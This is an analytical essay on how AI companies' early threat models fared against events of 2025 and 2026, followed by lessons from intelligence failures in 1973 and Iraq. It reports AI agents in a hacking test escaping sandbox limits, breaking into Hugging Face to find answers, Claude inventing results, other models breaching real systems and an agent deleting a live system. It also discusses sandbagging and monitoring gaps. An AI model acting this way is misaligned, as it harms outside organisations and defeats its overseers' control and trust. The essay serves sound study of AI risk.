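In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November it described a more ambitious case, in which a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 companies and government agencies and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

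Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little evidence for anyone to check its account of the attack. Anthropic noted that Claude exaggerated its successes and sometimes invented results, so the attackers still had to check its work.

These cases only partly match the threat model of a novice with a chatbot. The August report included someone who sold ransomware and apparently could not have written it without Claude. But the group in the November report was an organised, state-backed team, and it used an agent.

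Anthropic had listed hacking as a danger since 2023 but had set no threshold for it. A threshold like OpenAI's might not have changed much in 2025, because OpenAI did not treat any of its models as High for hacking until February 2026, about five months after Anthropic detected the Chinese campaign. Either the models of 2025 were not yet dangerous enough to justify special safeguards, or OpenAI's threshold was too high to cover misuse that was already happening. Anthropic found the campaign by monitoring its customers' accounts, which did not require a threshold.

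### What OpenAI's hacking threshold changed

By 2026 the models were much better at hacking. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave selected organisations access so they could fix flaws before attackers found them.

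OpenAI used its risk threshold to guide its response. Coulton reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (2025) that in December 2025 the company was already planning as though new models could reach the High level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached Critical, a conclusion it had come to only the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing.

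| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Separate threshold for hacking | None | Since December 2023 |
| Main step before summer 2026 | Kept Mythos Preview from the public | Added safeguards for a model it treated as High |
| Break-ins by its models during tests | Four incidents, disclosed between July and September 2026 | Hugging Face and several other services, disclosed in July and August 2026 |
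| Position in August 2026 | No pause needed if it followed its safeguards | Paused some work and delayed Astra |

Anthropic's August position comes from Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which called it a reversal of the companies' usual roles.

The threshold seems to have affected how quickly and openly OpenAI acted more than whether it acted. Its staff did not have to argue about whether hacking was serious enough to count, and outsiders could compare the decision with a published text. But Anthropic had no threshold for hacking and still took the more drastic step of withholding a model. The comparison is rough, since the companies had different models and managers.

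The breach of Hugging Face makes it even harder to tell how much the written threshold slowed OpenAI down. OpenAI announced its finding about Astra 17 days after disclosing the breach, and might have slowed down without the finding. It later linked a two-week pause in some of its training to the breach, as did *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI also held back its largest training run until 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place. The tighter rules for Astra did follow from the threshold, so the threshold explains some of the slowdown, but the accidental breach explains some of the rest.

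### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The models were not allowed to use the internet, and agents working on different tasks were not supposed to communicate. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around both restrictions, entered the company's own research systems and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers.

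The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories, and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which cites OpenAI's technical report. An unreleased research model did most of the damage and GPT-5.6 Sol did a smaller part, while Astra was not involved.

The agents were cheating on a test. Of the tasks they discussed with one another, 93% came from the 198 that no model had solved. Most of the agents already had the expected answer but wrongly reasoned that the grader would also check how they had found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days, although this could not raise their scores.

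The trouble in 2026 started with persistent agents, very hard tasks and no accepted way of giving up, whereas the autonomous AI that people pictured in 2023 would set out to survive and spread. There was some overlap, since a few agents drifted from their own tasks into collecting access and information for the group. ARC had been right to test for independent action, but a company looking only for attempts at survival could have missed how the trouble began.

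OpenAI's way of testing for misuse also contributed. Under its 2025 framework, a test should show the most that an attacker could get out of a model, so testers use the strongest settings and a version that hardly ever refuses. That is sensible when the danger is a person outside the company, but when the model's own behaviour is also a danger, the test gives a model that is good at hacking a difficult target and removes most of its restraints. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its part in the breach, it explained that it had deliberately left its usual protections off to measure the models' full ability. It later found that the instructions and software it used in ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems during ExploitGym.

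OpenAI had addressed the danger of misaligned models inside the company. Its 2025 framework required protections against them before large-scale internal use of any model rated High for hacking, as GPT-5.6 Sol was. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the 2025 text, called its coverage of internal use much better than the old version's single sentence on alignment, but considered the proposed safeguards inadequate. It is also unclear whether a hacking test on a research model counts as large-scale internal use. The legal framework OpenAI published in May 2026 had a similar limit, since it applied to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones.

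OpenAI's monitoring had the same gap. The company had concentrated on staff use of its agents and on its most advanced training runs, which it said it had considered the highest-risk work. It did not monitor the tests in which the breach happened. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

People inside OpenAI also saw warnings but did not fully act on them. In late May, a team noticed agents communicating and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue, according to Axios. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, the security team fixed the affected system and the tests resumed. The people leading that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating, so they treated the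 outage as a security problem and did not see that the models' behaviour was also a problem.

A threat model that treated tests as dangerous work would probably have changed this. It would have given OpenAI a reason to run its monitors, and the staff who saw the June alarm a reason to stop. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be somewhat generous, because the company used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. Better communication between teams might also have been enough, even with the old threat model. OpenAI was able to act on such behaviour where it was looking for it. On 20 July, the day before it disclosed its role, the company reported that it had temporarily suspended access to another internal model after it got round controls.

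Other companies had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests, after a configuration mistake connected them to the internet. Google confirmed that its models had entered other companies' systems too. A mistake by an outside testing firm let a Meta model do the same, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in hacking tests, all but a few of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Companies with quite different frameworks had assumed that their test environments would contain the models, so the wording of OpenAI's framework can't be the main cause.

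### How old was OpenAI's framework?

On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, "most of which dates back to 2023". That date seems to contradict the framework's extensive revision in April 2025. In its own post that day, OpenAI used milder language, promising to "evolve" the framework and build on it. The company also briefed reporters that day and may have spoken more strongly to them.

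Comparing the two versions explains much of the disagreement. In the revision, OpenAI removed persuasion, dropped two of the four risk levels and added protections for internal use. A reader who dated the whole document to 2023 would miss these changes. However, the description of Critical hacking ability, which Astra met, is largely the original one. One way to reach that level is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal, and OpenAI kept the wording of this criterion unchanged from the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023).

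The other way to meet the threshold became easier. In 2023, a model had to find and exploit unknown flaws in all software without human help. In 2025, OpenAI reduced this to many well-protected critical systems. Under the 2023 wording, a model as capable as Astra could have failed this condition because it could not break into a few programs. OpenAI had therefore updated the threshold usefully, and the older part of the text still described the danger of 2026 well enough that the company acted.

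OpenAI's Critical threshold was better developed than the safeguards that went with it. In 2025, OpenAI promised to halt development of any model that reached the threshold until it had specified suitable safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before that happened. When Astra reached the threshold, OpenAI set new security rules within weeks and let work continue where it met them. One could say OpenAI kept its promise, since it had now specified the safeguards, or object that it was writing the rules while the model was already in development.

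OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September that it was still working on a framework to formalise its new practices. By then it had released Astra, which OpenAI (2026) described as its first model at the Critical level for hacking. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. Treating research as a stage with its own dangers addresses the gap that the July tests exposed.

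### Persuasion

When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, it left the problem partly to society and partly to its other policies, including the misuse investigations it mentioned in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). thezvi agreed that society had to deal with some of the problem but thought this did not excuse OpenAI. He also asked o3, an OpenAI model, and got the answer that the company's argument was "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and that persuasion should go back at least on the research list.

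Experiments in 2026 found that AI models had become very persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) reported that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla studied 3,160 people. A chatbot that covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point over eight weeks. One openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

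An AI that outdoes debate champions is well above OpenAI's old Medium level, which described a model about as persuasive as ordinary human writing or a conversation with a typical person. High meant matching a "country-wide change agent", someone able to affect a national election. The experiments don't establish that, because a large effect on people who sit through a conversation is different from a large effect on a country. A rough way to combine the two is:

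average shift in opinion = share of people reached × average shift among them

Covert persuasion has a weak effect on each person but could matter about as much as open persuasion if a very popular product did it. If a campaign persuaded 2% of voters to have an open conversation and each moved by 21 points, the average across all voters would shift by 0.42 points. If half of all voters used a chatbot that covertly moved them by 1 point, the average would shift by 0.5 points. These figures assume that the effects last, and a change in someone's view of an economic policy need not change their vote.

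This calculation supports both sides. A test of the model alone cannot measure how many people it will reach, so OpenAI had some reason to treat persuasion as a problem for society. But the company that runs a popular chatbot knows its reach better than anyone else, and it can check for covert persuasion in its own product.

If OpenAI had kept the persuasion category, its 2023 rule against releasing models above Medium risk would have required it to test each new model's persuasiveness and, if the risk was High, reduce it before release. It is less clear how OpenAI could have reduced that risk, since a persuasive essay on taxes looks much the same whether a student or a propagandist asks for it.

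OpenAI has caught some campaigns through the investigations it relied on instead. In October 2026, it banned accounts linked to Russian and Iranian influence operations, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Some of the Russian claims had already spread so far that officials had to deny them, while the Iranian operation's AI-written comments seem to have attracted little attention. Investigating campaigns after they have begun can limit them, but it cannot show how persuasive a model is before people use it.

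### Harms to individual people

The frontier safety frameworks of 2023 focused on disasters, but people have also suffered from chatbots in more ordinary ways. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility. That October, the company estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07%, or about 560,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

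Those figures show how many vulnerable people could be affected if a model responded badly. They do not measure harm that ChatGPT caused. Any product with so many users will have many who are in distress, and some of them may find a chatbot helpful.

OpenAI says its framework was never meant to cover everything. In 2025 it noted that its other safety work dealt with many smaller harms, and that it set a high bar in the framework so that the worst risks would get enough attention. It also said it would keep studying how models affected users' emotional wellbeing. This division of work is reasonable, provided that the other policies are backed by serious tests and enough authority to delay a release.

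Ten days after OpenAI published the revised framework, it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and too readily agreed with them. It began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI later acknowledged that its release process had no specific test for such flattery, and that it had released the update even though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. It then decided to treat problems of this kind as a possible reason to stop a release. The early threat models had not overlooked the danger, since the GPT-4 System Card covered both advice on self-harm and excessive trust in a model.

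A different frontier threat model might have led to a test sooner, but only if it had added up harm across many users. A catastrophe threshold of thousands of deaths works well for a single attack, and investigators can usually tell whether one has happened. When harm is spread across millions of private conversations, it is hard to tell which deaths would have occurred without the chatbot. Ordinary product safety rules seem better suited to this problem because they don't require a disaster of that size.

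Fraud had a minor place in OpenAI's first framework. The company expected a model at the Medium level of persuasion to help with "typical scams or spear phishers", meaning people who send deceptive messages to chosen targets. Since OpenAI allowed the release of Medium models, keeping the persuasion category would not have prevented much ordinary fraud. The losses can still be large. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. Banks and employers can stop some of these payments with a second check, however persuasive the video is.

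Predicting sexual deepfakes needed even less foresight, because people had been making them since about 2017. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had it sexualise photographs of real women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI restricted the feature after a public outcry and the start of official investigations.

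The ability to edit a photograph in this way is far below a catastrophe threshold, and xAI could have blocked most such requests before launch. As defenders of the frontier frameworks would point out, other policies were meant to deal with this harm, and most large AI companies did forbid it. The failure was mainly xAI's decision to offer a product with weak restrictions, and shifting its safety staff's attention away from biological weapons would not have fixed that.

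### The costs of too much weight

Overestimating a threat also has drawbacks. A filter that blocks dangerous biology requests also blocks some harmless ones, and because attackers are so rare, it can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose one request in a million is dangerous, and a filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests and 0.1% of harmless ones. It will block about 1,050 harmless requests for every dangerous one.

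That may still be worthwhile if the dangerous request could lead to a pandemic. It would be much harder to justify if novices could do little with the answer. Whether they could do more was still unclear when the laboratory trials of 2025 ended.

Anthropic's early filters were fairly burdensome. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported that the system increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing. Anthropic later reduced both increases considerably. But the effect on users is uneven, and an average doesn't capture this. Someone asking for a recipe will never notice a biology filter, while a virologist may run into it every day. Anthropic designed its narrow filter around novices and known weapons, which left most biologists unaffected, including some whose work it later found worrying. The broader restrictions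 on Claude Fable 5 cover more of the dangerous research and probably more medical research too.

Shifting attention to hacking has similar drawbacks. OpenAI expected Astra's protections to inconvenience users more at launch than it wanted them to in the long run. They could interrupt people defending their own computer systems, and sometimes people running long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

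Resources inside the companies are harder to count. Karnofsky was unsure whether Anthropic's protection against jailbreaks had deserved so much effort. Beyond the research, staff had to put filters into each product, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose work the filters blocked, and make sure that other companies selling access to Claude used them too. Karnofsky wondered whether moderate protection on many subjects would have been better than very strong protection on a few. He also thought that some of the skills Anthropic had gained would be useful against other kinds of misuse, even if the priority was wrong.

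He similarly doubted that preventing the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) deserved as much effort as it received, and accepted some responsibility for having stressed it in the past. The break-ins of summer 2026 strengthen this doubt, because companies were running those models themselves and no weights had been stolen. Still, a stolen model with Astra's abilities would be dangerous in anyone's hands, and OpenAI strengthened the protection of its weights when it found that Astra might be Critical.

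## What do intelligence failures teach, and do the remedies work?

Intelligence agencies have studied for fifty years how sensible assumptions turn into serious mistakes. Two of their best-documented failures, over Egypt in 1973 and Iraq in 2002, began with beliefs that were reasonable when analysts first adopted them. The best-known remedy, a method for comparing hypotheses, has not made analysts more accurate in controlled tests. Better evidence supports training people to avoid bias, averaging several people's estimates, and scoring predictions.

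### Egypt and Syria, 1973

On 6 October 1973, the Jewish holiday of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel and took its army by surprise. A government inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), put much of the blame on a belief that Israelis called "the conception". According to this belief, Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, and Syria would attack only together with Egypt.

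The belief came from a good source, the documents and discussions that Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's former president, had passed to Israel (Oren 2023, *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War*). Egypt's leaders wanted more strike aircraft before going to war, and Israel did not expect the aircraft to arrive before 1974 or 1975. For a while the belief also predicted events well. According to Shalom (2024), the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, told ministers in April 1973 that an Egyptian attack in May was very unlikely, and none came that month.

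By early summer Egypt had Scud missiles, which could threaten Israeli cities much as the aircraft would have. Israeli analysts argued about the missiles and decided that Egypt probably could not use them yet. They also underestimated the chance that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, would fight before he had everything he wanted.

Warnings reached military intelligence in the last week before the war. On 1 and 3 October, a lieutenant in Southern Command gave his superior documents that pointed to Egyptian war preparations, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. The forces along both fronts were larger than ever. Analysts explained the Syrian build-up as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise like those of earlier years. Because these explanations seemed good enough, Zeira did not use his other means of collecting information, which might have shown they were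 wrong.

On 5 October, the day before the attack, the official estimate was still that war was unlikely. By then, five of the six senior analysts who covered Egypt and Syria had come to think war was certain or highly likely, but the leaders who read the estimate did not know this. Only one body in Israel assessed intelligence, so the cabinet had no rival estimate to compare with it. At about 4.30 the next morning Zeira reported that war would begin at 18.00, but it began at about 14.00.

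Zeira's deputy for research told the commission that he had been flexible and had reassessed the conception from time to time. The commission checked his department's documents and found that they never departed from it. This is a reason to judge an AI company's openness by what it has published and changed, rather than by how its staff describe their own thinking.

Another assumption did as much damage. Zeira had promised the army enough warning to call up its reserves, and the army had built its plans on that promise, with no detailed plan for holding both fronts with regular troops alone. AI companies often make a similar assumption, that tests will reveal early signs of a dangerous ability before the ability itself appears. Barnett and Thiergart call the evidence for this "safety buffer" poor, because the early signs and the dangerous ability could arrive together.

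Oren thinks the commission blamed the wrong people. About 36 hours before the war, Israel's leaders began to set the official estimate aside and treat an attack as possible, but they still did not call up the reserves because they believed the regular army could stop any attack. Doran, in *Hidden Calculation Behind Yom Kippur War*, also argues that leaders would have underestimated the attack even if they had known it was coming. On this view, a better estimate would have helped less than the commission implied. Similarly, before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had foreseen the danger but did not monitor the tests where it arose.

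### Iraq, 1990 to 2003

American analysts at first underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme. As of November 1990, they had found no coordinated effort to build a weapon and judged that Iraq probably would not have one until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq had hidden a large programme and had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had expected.

That discovery influenced American assessments for more than a decade, according to *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005). In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and probably had up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no attempt to rebuild the nuclear programme after 1991, no biological stockpiles and no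 substantial chemical ones.

The commission, led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, did not think it had been unreasonable to suspect Iraq, but it found that the suspicion had "hardened into a presumption". Analysts began to demand proof that Iraq had no weapons, and some treated contrary evidence as a sign of deception. When Iraq tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, most agencies decided the tubes were for enriching uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts dismissed the rocket explanation as a cover story.

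Failing to find weapons should have lowered analysts' confidence even if Iraq was very good at hiding them. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that weapons exist, so the odds are 9 to 1, and thinks that an inspection would miss them 80% of the time. An inspection always finds nothing if there is nothing to find. After n empty inspections, the odds that weapons exist are:

odds = 9 × 0.8ⁿ

One empty inspection lowers the analyst's confidence only from 90% to about 88%, which is easy to ignore. Ten lower it to about 49%, unless the same hiding place would defeat every inspection, in which case ten are hardly more informative than one. An analyst who attributes every empty inspection to good hiding stays at 90% however many there are. In early 2003, UN inspectors in Iraq were finding little, and the British inquiry into the same failure was surprised that nobody had re-evaluated the intelligence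 in response.

American analysts also built new estimates on old ones without carrying the doubts forward, which the commission called "layering". The figure of 500 tons was based largely on gaps in Iraq's accounts of its old stocks. The claim that Iraq had made much of this in the past year was based on satellite pictures of trucks at ammunition depots, and analysts assumed the trucks were moving chemical weapons. Between 2001 and 2002 the United States had more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites, and analysts who did not know this mistook some of the increase in pictures for an increase in activity.

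Errors also spread from one subject to another. Some chemical weapons analysts had begun to think that Iraq had little left. Then a source code-named Curveball, who turned out to be making things up, described mobile biological weapons laboratories. The chemical analysts reasoned that if Iraq was hiding biological weapons, it was probably hiding chemical ones too.

Britain's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Committee of Privy Counsellors, 2004), often called the Butler report, found that past underestimates had influenced analysts for longer than past overestimates. It also found that officials sometimes adopted a worst-case estimate for good reasons, labelled it as one, and then left the label out of later papers. For example, British assessments mentioned Iraqi plague weapons until March 2003, although little new intelligence had arrived and most of the existing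 intelligence was old or unconvincing.

Precautions against AI could lose their caveats in the same way. Anthropic adopted its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, so anyone who later cites them as evidence that the model could help novices make weapons is repeating the British mistake. AI companies could also overreact to the break-ins of summer 2026, as the agencies did to the surprise of 1991, and start to see sabotage in every unexplained action by a model.

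The British committee thought much better of the assessments of Iraq's nuclear programme than of the chemical and biological ones. In the nuclear assessments, analysts pointed out where earlier assessments had been wrong, explained why, and considered other explanations. The same system produced both sets, so its chemical and biological failures were not inevitable, although those programmes were harder to assess.

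### Equipment and hands-on skill

The sociologist of science Kathleen Vogel found a more specific bias in American assessments of biological weapons. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), she argues that analysts paid too much attention to technology and too little to the people and organisations that have to make it work. Her cases include Soviet anthrax production, the supposed Iraqi mobile laboratories and two experiments in which scientists built viruses from synthetic DNA.

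The virus experiments alarmed many people because the scientists had published their methods. Vogel interviewed those involved and found that the work also depended on know-how the published papers did not convey. In one experiment, researchers made poliovirus with a cell extract that was hard to prepare well, even in a laboratory with long experience of it.

The reasoning about the aluminium tubes had a similar weakness, because analysts mainly asked whether Iraq could use them to enrich uranium rather than whether the tubes were well suited to it. AI developers take a comparable risk when they infer from a model's high score on a written biology test that it could help someone make a weapon. But Vogel's argument can also become an untested assumption, so her work is a reason to measure practical skill, as the laboratory trial of 2025 did.

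### Why reasonable people keep old assumptions

Richards Heuer, who worked at the CIA for decades, thought that analysts could not do without assumptions. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), he wrote that people form a view quickly and then fit new information into it. He cited an experiment in which people tried to recognise a picture as it slowly came into focus. Those who started when the picture was very blurred needed a sharper image to recognise it than those who started later, because their early wrong guesses interfered.

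People who formed their view of AI risk in 2022 and 2023 had very unclear evidence to work from. If Heuer was right, some of them will need stronger evidence of a new danger than a newcomer would, even if they are better informed. Heuer noticed that an analyst new to a subject sometimes sees what experienced colleagues have missed. A company could therefore ask a few new employees to write their own threat models before they read the official ones.

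In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis examines the Iraq failure and the CIA's failure to foresee the Iranian revolution. He describes how American analysts expected the Shah of Iran to use force if the protests became seriously dangerous. When he did not, they concluded that the protests were not dangerous. The assumption was reasonable, but events could prove it wrong only when it was too late to act. An AI company would make the same kind of mistake if it assumed that any dangerous model would first cause a small accident, and then took the absence of accidents as a sign that its models were safe.

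Jervis was more sympathetic to the Iraq analysts than many of their critics were. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors, and was still obstructing them, so it was sensible to infer that he had something to hide. Jervis thought better analysis would have made the agencies less certain, but probably would not have led them to conclude that Iraq had no weapons. The WMD Commission, likewise, mainly faulted analysts for not being open enough about how much they were assuming.

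### How far the comparison with AI goes

The greatest difference is access. American agencies knew little about what was happening inside Iraq's weapons programmes, whereas an AI company can question its own model thousands of times and change the conditions each time. Outsiders can also test released models and publish what they find, which makes much of the evidence public. An AI company that holds on to a false belief about its current models therefore has less excuse than the Iraq analysts had.

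The comparison with intelligence analysis fits future AI models better than existing ones. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators can interact directly with an existing model but have to infer what its successors will do. Many important threat models concern systems one or two years away, so a company has to reason about them from indirect evidence, much as analysts in 1973 had to reason about Egypt's intentions.

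Direct access is also less useful if a model can detect that it is being tested. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a misaligned model might perform badly on purpose to hide its abilities. Developers can set traps that give a model a chance to misbehave, but good behaviour in a trap is weak evidence that the model is safe. As in Iraq, an evaluator might then treat every good result as concealment. The calculation about empty inspections suggests instead that a good result should raise confidence a little if an unsafe model would sometimes fail the test. Repeating the test adds almost nothing if the model detects it every time, so testers need to vary the tests.

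AI also changes faster than most of what intelligence agencies study. Israel's belief about Egyptian air power was useful for several years before the facts changed, but an assumption about what AI agents can't do may last only a few months. A review process that would have been fast enough for Israel in the early 1970s could be much too slow for an AI company.

Some AI risks involve no human enemy. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) applied a framework that security analysts use to profile attackers to AI systems operating outside human control. They also interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as intelligence, cybersecurity and AI safety. One of their two threat models describes an agent that escapes and gathers resources. The other describes an agent that an institution deploys on purpose but that goes beyond what its operators intended, which current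 systems can do.

In their example of the second kind, from December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was supposed to fix a routine bug but instead deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Intelligence analysts usually ask what an opponent wants and what the opponent is hiding, and neither question would have helped much here. Bollinger and colleagues also found that people check an agent's work less carefully as it proves useful, so a threat model for such systems has to cover the operators too. They describe their approach as exploratory because, in June 2026, they knew of no confirmed loss of control to test it on.

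AI companies also differ from intelligence agencies in that they sell what they assess, so neither case offers a close parallel to the commercial pressure Anthropic faced over its old thresholds. The WMD Commission looked for evidence that political pressure had altered the Iraq analysts' judgements and found none.

Hindsight is a problem in both fields. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975) described an unfamiliar historical war to his subjects and told some of them how it had ended. Those who knew the outcome thought it had been more likely than the others did. Brookings' *The fog of certainty* argues that Israeli intelligence had enough warning signs in 1973, but the important ones are much easier to pick out after the attack. The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War* reports that at least 93% of Egyptian officers did not know two days beforehand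 that the war was coming. Similarly, only a handful of Saddam Hussein's advisers knew about some of his decisions to destroy weapons.

Governments also set up inquiries mainly after failures, which makes assumptions look more dangerous than they are. The British committee also looked at successes, such as Libya, which analysts suspected in the same years of running a secret nuclear programme that inspectors later confirmed. A fair test of the early AI threat models has to count the dangers they got right and use only what their authors could have known in 2023.

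### Testing the comparison of hypotheses

After the Iraq failure, the United States and Britain tried to make analysts question their assumptions more systematically. A 2004 US law required agencies to use structured techniques that hardly anyone had tested. Heuer had developed one of the best known, the analysis of competing hypotheses.

In analysis of competing hypotheses, an analyst draws a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst then rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 for highly inconsistent to 2 for highly consistent, adds up only the negative ratings, and chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it. This is meant to stop people from collecting support for what they already believe.

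The scoring can give strange results. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, imagine one explanation with ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another with 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The method ranks the second higher, though it has almost no evidence in its favour, because its negative ratings total −1 rather than −2.

In the experiment behind that paper, 50 British intelligence analysts tried to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The researchers randomly chose half of them to train in the method for half a day and then use it. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the local population. Analysts also received twelve clues, such as the man's languages, and figures for how common each clue was in each tribe. The correct answer was the tribe with 30% of the population, which had a 46% chance of being his. The table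 gives results from a second paper on the same experiment, *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019).

| What the analysts did | With the method | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how informative each clue was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
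| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The method made analysts more thorough with the clues but no better at finding the answer. One likely reason is that most of them ignored how common each tribe was. Judged on the clues alone, the smallest tribe is the most likely answer, at about 36%, but its true chance is 8%. Someone assessing AI risk makes the same error if they consider what a model could help an attacker do but not how many people would try.

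Mandel and colleagues found that analysts who didn't use the method gave slightly more accurate probabilities than those who did. The researchers got a much larger improvement by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to obey basic rules, such as adding up to 100%, and then averaging across analysts. Together these steps reduced the average error by 61%. An AI company that asks a panel of experts about a threat could do the same at almost no cost.

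Other tests have also been discouraging. Earlier studies were very small, and one, with 24 participants, found that the method reduced bias in people without analytic experience but not in those who had it. *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2020) found no bias for the method to correct, and participants did not apply it properly. In *Cognitive Bias in Intelligence Analysis* (2020), Martha Whitesmith reports experiments in which the method did not reduce confirmation bias or the effect of the order in which people received the evidence.

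The British experiment gave participants the four possible answers, so it could not test whether the method helps people think of explanations they would otherwise have missed. That might have been the method's main benefit in the Iraq case, where hardly anyone considered the possibility that Saddam Hussein had destroyed his weapons but wanted to look strong. The evidence therefore counts more against the method's scoring than against listing alternatives.

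### Stated assumptions and attacker profiles

The closest equivalent in AI is to write down the assumptions behind a risk assessment. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to state and justify them whenever they argue that a system is safe. This would let outsiders see where an argument might fail, but the Israeli case shows that stating assumptions is not enough. The conception was an explicit belief about particular weapons, and analysts could have checked it against what Egypt was receiving. A stated assumption is much more useful if it comes with an observation that would count against it, a date for the next check and the name of the person responsible.

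Zhang wants evaluators to decide on a profile of the attacker before they test a model. Zhang compares this to medical researchers publishing their plans before a trial, which makes it harder to change the question after seeing the results.

Medicine offers some evidence that such plans matter. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large, publicly funded American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit. After researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

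A profile written in advance would stop a company from testing novices and then drawing conclusions about state laboratories. But using only one profile, year after year, could further entrench the early threat model. Evaluators should write at least one profile for an expert team and, where an AI agent could cause the harm by itself, describe the agent and its access.

### Training people to notice bias

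Training has reduced bias in experiments more than many psychologists once expected. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Carey Morewedge and colleagues gave people a single session with either a computer game or a video about common biases. In the game, players made biased judgements, received feedback and practised. One of the two experiments covered anchoring. Immediately afterwards, the games reduced bias by at least 32% and the videos by at least 19%. Two months or more later, the reductions were still at least 24% for the games and 19% for the videos.

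These tests covered the same biases as the training, so participants may simply have learned to recognise that kind of question. A later study by Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) addressed this objection by following 290 graduate students who took similar training either before or after working on a business case. The students did not know that the case was connected to the training. Those trained beforehand were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the case's initial hypothesis.

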